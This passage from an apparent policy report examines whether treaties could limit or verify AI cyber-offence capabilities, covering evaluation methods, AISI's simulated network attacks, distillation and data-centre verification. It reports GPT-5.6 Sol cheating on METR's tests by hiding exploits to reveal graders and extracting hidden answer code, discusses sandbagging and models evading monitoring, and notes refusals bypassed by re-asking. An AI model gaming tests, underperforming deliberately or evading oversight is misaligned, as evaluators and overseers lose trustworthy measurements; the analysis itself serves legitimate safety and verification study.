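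Some tests also become too easy to measure the upper limit of a model's ability. The longest task in AISI's cyber suite takes an expert an estimated 12 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, without the 2.5-million-token cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

Measured ability also depends on whether the model may try again after a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers in each run and gave credit if any of them was correct. Counting only the first or the last answer lowered the success rate on most of the benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra answers added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when it did not. Such feedback is realistic for many hacking tasks, because an intruder can usually tell whether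 an exploit worked, but less realistic for unsolved scientific problems.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026 METR (2026), an American research organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, at a 50 per cent chance of success. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a method the task forbids, as cheating. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to check its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

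| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is very wide. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

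METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for measuring software work, since stealing an answer does not show that the model could have written the program. For a limit on cyber abilities, the same rule could exclude relevant evidence, because a model that breaks into the checking software has carried out a small hack even though it failed the assigned task.

METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two honest evaluators could therefore use the same model weights and scoring rule but get different time horizons because one described the forbidden methods more clearly.

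### Safeguards and further training

A model that refuses to write an exploit fails the task, but the refusal does not show that it lacks the ability. Developers train some safeguards into the model's weights, so that it declines harmful requests. Other safeguards are separate programs that monitor customers' requests. The developer can switch these programs off, and they do not cover a copy of the model run on another computer.

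A score with safeguards on is therefore useful for judging what a customer can do with the public service, but a declaration of what a state could do with its own model would need the score with safeguards off. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final version and one without the usual safeguards.

People who download an open-weight model can often undo its refusal training easily, and sometimes they do not need to. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, and that AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

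Anyone who holds the files of a declared model can train it further. This changes the weights, so the result is no longer exactly the model that the state declared. Developers also continue to work on a model under the same name, and each saved version, or checkpoint, can have different abilities. A declaration would therefore have to identify the checkpoint as well as the model.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

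AISI's cyber ranges resemble a real operation more closely than short hacking exercises do. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to explore it, move from machine to machine and finally take over all of it. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

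| Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint tested (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |

Counting the steps each model completed gives a finer comparison. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint completed an average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6 an average of 16. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did no special elicitation for them.

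Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as three successes in ten against six in ten would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Better evidence of improvement comes from a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. The first checkpoint never completed it, while the newer one completed it in three of ten attempts.

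Measured ability also depends on the computing budget. AISI found that no model could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, four times the limit in AISI's standard comparisons, would have reported that no model could carry out the attack.

The range is also in some ways easier to attack than a real company. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open ranges that adds some defensive pressure, leading models triggered honeypots (decoy systems that reveal an intruder) and left other warning signs. Their results also varied from one run to the next.

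AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. With their cyber safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

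Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well on the simulated machines. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines before reaching protected services, but a mistake in the router's configuration let them skip that step. These conditions made the attack easier, but AISI noted that a better harness, a larger budget or help from a person could improve the models' results.

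Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The same score could therefore overstate the danger to a bank with a good security team and understate it for a company with a neglected network.

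### Models that recognise a test

Scores would be even harder to interpret if a model behaved differently during a test. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises signs that it is being tested, such as a fictional company or an unusually tidy problem. This need not change the result, since the model may mention that the task looks artificial and then complete it anyway. Sandbagging means that a model deliberately does worse than it could. A developer might train a model to do this, or the model might learn that low scores have advantages.

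METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. METR reported that the model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, but did not say how often. Most of the misconduct METR described raised the model's scores, which is evidence that the model could exploit a test, but not that it deliberately failed one.

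METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. But such reports cannot include undetected failures. METR warned that a future model with fewer visible problems might have learned to evade monitoring, and that outside evaluators could not settle this with ordinary tests before release. To do so, they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

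Evaluators can look for underperformance by reading the model's chain of thought, comparing its results on similar tasks, or training it briefly on the task. A large improvement after a little training would suggest the model already had most of the ability. None of these checks is conclusive, since a model can leave its reasons out of the chain of thought and the training can also teach it something new.

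A state that wanted to declare a low score could get one even if the model were not deceptive. It could test the model with an unhelpful harness and a small token limit, and describe both accurately.

### What success and failure can prove

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test, even if it fails on later attempts. Evaluators have to check that the success is genuine, because the model may have stolen the answer, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did, or benefited from a mistake in the set-up.

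Failing a test proves much less about a model's ability than passing it does. GPT-5.6 Sol could not get past the first level of a game in one harness but finished the same game in another. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower test because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so AISI learned little about how well it could attack the industrial equipment behind them.

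A model can fail a test repeatedly and still be useful to an attacker. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing an attack in any one run. It would have a 60 per cent chance of failing ten runs in a row, and an evaluator might then report that it cannot do the task. An attacker who made 60 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Those attempts would cost about $5,100 at $85 a run, which is what AISI paid for 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6. In a defended network, the early failures might alert the victim, but the attacker could spread the attempts over many victims.

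This difference is a problem for a limit on ability. A state can show that a model exceeds the limit by demonstrating the ability once, but to show that a model stays below it, the state would have to prove that no harness, budget or number of attempts would produce the ability.

### How far thorough elicitation helps

Evaluators can reply that they do not need proof, because the remaining uncertainty may become small enough for a treaty if they try hard enough to get the best from a model. Some evidence supports them. AISI says that before November 2025, a larger budget rarely changed the results of its cyber tests, because many models soon lost track of the task. For those models, a test with a modest budget probably came fairly close to the best result possible with a simple harness.

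Some later results also level off. On SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues gained almost nothing by going beyond the usual limits. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low number of steps, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high number. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, found a similar pattern for models from different periods. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that additional tokens bring diminishing gains and eventually stop helping, although the largest useful budget has grown over time.

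AISI wants to use this pattern to define a "minimum informative budget", by checking whether a model still solves new tasks as the budget rises. If it does not, a low score is more likely to reflect low ability than a test that ended too soon. Evaluators could also require the developer's own harness, test with safeguards off and repeat each task many times. These steps would rule out a poor harness, safeguards and bad luck as explanations for a failure.

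But an unsuitable harness can keep a score low even at the highest effort setting. Astra reached only 62.7 per cent at that setting in the Standard harness, and a tester with only that score could not have known that another harness would raise it to nearly 100. McFadyen and colleagues likewise treat their own results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit. They also found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets, so an elicitation standard that was thorough enough for the models of 2025 could be inadequate for those of 2026.

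Good elicitation also requires a developer who wants it to succeed. OpenAI gave METR a guide to its harness, access to the chain of thought and a version of the model without guard rails. A state trying to stay below a treaty limit would have reason to withhold such help, or to stop trying to improve the elicitation once the score was low enough.

It could still truthfully declare something narrower, for example that a named checkpoint completed The Last Ones in none of ten attempts, with safeguards off, a specified harness and 100 million tokens per attempt. An inspector with access to the model could repeat the test and would probably notice a grossly false report. But the declaration would not be a reliable guide to how the model would perform on an eleventh attempt, or with a harness written the following month.

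## Which of these properties AI models share

If a test score is too uncertain to limit, negotiators could try to limit the models themselves, or the computers that train and run them. A model is a set of files, so it shares some of the properties that make exploits hard to count. But it needs much more hardware than an exploit, and it keeps working after others learn about it.

### Copying

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up about 2.1 terabytes. Rounding them to 4 bits shrinks the files to about 0.5 terabytes, though it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Either version fits on a portable drive. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the larger version would take under five hours to copy and the smaller one about 70 minutes. Under New START, hosts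 had 24 hours to bring inspectors to a base, which would be ample time to move a model elsewhere.

A limit on copies would therefore work no better for models than for exploits. Counting distinct models would also be difficult, because the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of the same model have different digital fingerprints but behave much alike.

Nobody can recall openly released weights, so a treaty that capped open-weight models would be limiting something that every state could already have.

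Unlike an exploit, a copy of a large model is useless without suitable chips. Even the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 needs more than 500 gigabytes of fast memory. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least seven of them, and in practice a server with eight. The 16-bit version needs at least 27 H100s. A state with a thousand 4-bit copies on drives and one eight-chip server could run only one copy at a time, though that copy could work on many tasks in parallel. Limiting chips would limit how much a state could use its models. Smaller models can run on a single chip or even a laptop, so limiting chips would constrain their use much less.

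### Durability

A patch can't disable a model the way it can disable an exploit, because a model does not depend on a flaw in someone else's product. A company can stop offering a model to customers, but the company's own copy still works. The exploits a model writes will expire like any others, but the model's owner can have it write more.

This would make declarations of models easier to interpret than declarations of exploits. If a state declared ten models one year and eight the next, the other two could not have disappeared by chance. The state must have deleted or hidden them. Inspectors still could not confirm a deletion, because another copy might be on a drive elsewhere.

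AI models do lose their lead as newer ones catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on Epoch's index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's figure, the lag would be closer to eight months. The private results may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the original. Even with an eight-month lag, anyone could download a rough equivalent of today's best model within a year.

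An old model's offensive value declines gradually and unevenly, even though the model works as well as it did on the day its developer finished it. Once software makers have run a similar model over their own code, they will probably have fixed many of the flaws the older model could find, so it would find fewer in up-to-date software. It would remain useful for much longer against organisations that rarely update their software.

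### What use gives away

A victim who captures an exploit has the exploit itself, whereas someone who queries a model over the internet normally receives its answers but not its weights. *DistillGuard* (2026) cites earlier research in which carefully designed queries recovered one type of layer from commercial language models, though this is far from a working model.

The answers can still help someone build an imitation, through a technique called distillation:

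1. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model a large number of questions or tasks.
2. The developer keeps the good answers, such as programs that pass their tests.
3. The developer trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar answers.

Companies routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review published in The Straits Times, covers more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe distilling American models. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using two OpenAI models to generate training material for smaller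 models.

American companies accuse Chinese competitors of doing this secretly and on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account might not have looked unusual. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that Chinese developers had moved on to more sophisticated methods that combined generated data, large-scale cleaning and further training, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

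In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six Chinese companies and said that distillation was the core of those companies' development strategy, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China publicly rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

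Anthropic could see the traffic on its own service, so its account is good evidence that somebody collected answers on a large scale. It is weaker evidence of how much those answers improved another model, since any training on them happened on other companies' computers. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 didn't come out until August 2025. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain part of the mismatch.

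Distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, according to the Reuters review. The student in the 2024 experiment was already a large, capable model before it was trained on o1's answers. Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation had helped Chinese models catch up. An American official said Washington considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

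Providers have not found a reliable way to prevent distillation. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that companies could also secretly switch those accounts to a weaker model. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that altering answers is unlikely to stop distillation because of dual use, since an answer good enough for a paying customer is also good enough to train a student model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) is more cautious. It describes such defences as at an early stage and finds that their apparent success depends on what researchers assume about the attacker. Developers who distil a model can also avoid its provider's monitoring by buying records of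 conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, Tom's Hardware reports.

A state that used its own model only for intrusions would reveal much less about the model than a company that sells access to one. Victims could record the commands sent to their networks, but they could not query the model millions of times. A state that rents a company's model instead exposes its operation to that company, as the attackers who used Claude Code did in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025.

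### Large training sites and small servers

Developers train the most advanced models at sites that are visible in satellite images. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest AI data centre in operation, with an estimated power capacity of 946 megawatts. An eight-chip server that could run the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 uses about 10 kilowatts, so Colossus 2 could power almost 95,000 such servers.

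The chips at a large data centre produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually has to go outside, on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* identifies this equipment as a main reason such sites are hard to hide. Rows of backup generators and an electrical substation also help analysts tell a data centre from a warehouse.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers use a picture of a building to estimate the number of chips inside. They count the cooling units and measure the fans, then use data on hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat the units can remove. From this they estimate the power available to the computers, and then the number of chips. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5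 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit gave almost exactly the same figure.

These estimates can be quite far off. Epoch AI believes its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. When its researchers mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

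The number of chips is less certain than the power, because it also depends on the type of chip. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts for its computers, and the rest of the equipment adds 74 per cent to the chips' own power use. It could hold about 57,000 chips that use 1,000 watts each, or about 82,000 that use 700 watts. Satellite images don't show which type is installed, so analysts infer it from company statements or from records of who has bought which chips.

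Satellite images provide evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's word. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's original Colossus site in Memphis, and found inconsistencies between companies' announcements and the images. Owners might also agree to declare their large sites. Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

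But a satellite picture does not show what the computers are doing. Epoch AI notes that companies may use one data centre to run experiments, train models and serve customers. Even the user can be unknown. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the site's user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Power meters inside a site would reveal more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that high-level measurements such as power draw may show whether a site is developing models or running finished ones, but not whether it is developing a prohibited kind. Inspectors could use such evidence to check a limit on the size of sites, but not a limit on the offensive abilities of the models trained there.

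Observers also miss some AI data centres. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30 to 79 per cent. A government with its own satellites and spies would probably do better, since the database relies on public sources and mostly covers the United States. But it could still miss some, because some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller sites.

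Running a finished model can be much harder to spot. An eight-chip server could sit in an ordinary computer room, so a cyber unit's offices would look much the same after it installed one. A thousand of these servers would need about 10 megawatts and would be more conspicuous, but a dangerous operation may not require that many, as GPT-6.2 Astra's cheap takeover of AISI's hardened test network suggests. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they acknowledge that a leading model may not need to run on that scale to be dangerous.

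### Inspecting a model

Inspectors who found a model running on a military server would have little evidence of its purpose. The 2025 espionage group carried out intrusions with Claude Code, which programmers also use for ordinary work. This supports Vaynman and Volpe's expectation that AI will fall into the "dead zone" of technologies that are hard to control. A treaty might restrict models trained specially on weapons data, but Baker and colleagues caution that small systems may be enough for narrow military purposes.

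If a rival's inspectors received the weights, they could copy them and have a working model that may have cost billions of dollars to develop. The owner would lose its lead, but its own copy would still work. The rival could also run the stolen model against its own networks and fix the flaws it found, which would make the model somewhat less useful against that rival. An exploit's owner has more to lose from an inspection, because the rival may then patch the flaw that the exploit depends on.

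Inspectors would also learn less from a model's weights than from an exploit's code. Researchers are developing methods to explain what a model's internal numbers do, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet produce conclusive evidence that AI experts would universally accept. Inspectors would need to run the model and test it, and the tests may not elicit everything it can do.

They may be able to do that without seeing the weights. Baker and colleagues describe a method based on Confidential Computing, a security feature built into some chips:

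1. The owner supplies the model in encrypted form, and the inspectors supply their encrypted test.
2. Both sides examine in advance the program that will receive the model and the test.
3. The chip gives the data only to that program, which runs the test.
4. The program releases a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", with a digital signature showing that it came from the agreed program.

AISI has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology. If the chips were secure, the method would largely remove the conflict between checking a model and exposing it, but it could not detect a model that the owner had never submitted.

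To look for undeclared models, Baker and colleagues propose keeping track of chips and their use instead of searching for files. Owners of large sites would declare their chips and the work they had done on them, and inspectors would check that the declared work accounted for nearly all the computing. They describe six largely independent ways of checking:

| Method | What it would contribute | What is missing or uncertain |
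|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Protection that a determined owner cannot defeat |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips, for comparison with declarations | Tools for analysing the data; the most thorough version needs redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power use and similar readings, for comparison with the declared work | Suitable sensors, accurate predictions of power use, and secure computers that both sides trust |
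| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | How many staff would know, and whether they would speak |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Whether staff could lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Evidence collected without the owner's cooperation | How much it would find, and whether other states could check it |

Alongside the power readings, trusted computers would repeat random parts of the declared training and compare the results with the owner's records. The owner might still fake records that pass this test, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such fakes among the unsolved problems.

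The chips' own security features are also a weak point. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers often cannot repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Network taps and sensors avoid some of this trouble because technicians could add them to existing equipment, but inspectors might need one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

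The methods that rely on staff are closest to ready, and they suit large training projects better than exploit development. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's report on Gemini lists 1,254. Hundreds of people are harder to keep quiet than one exploit developer. This advantage may shrink as AI takes over more of the research, and it hardly applies to a small team running a finished model.

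Baker and colleagues based their proposals on published research and 18 expert interviews. They found plausible answers to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect that owners could get around the hardware-based methods until engineers make substantial progress. Even sensors that accounted for 95 per cent of the computing at a site with 100,000 chips could miss 5,000 chips' worth of work, the equivalent of 625 eight-chip servers.

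That margin would also become more dangerous over time, because chips are improving and developers need ever less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any agreement could keep a particular ability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to oversee the newest and largest models, so that defenders have time to prepare before similar abilities spread.
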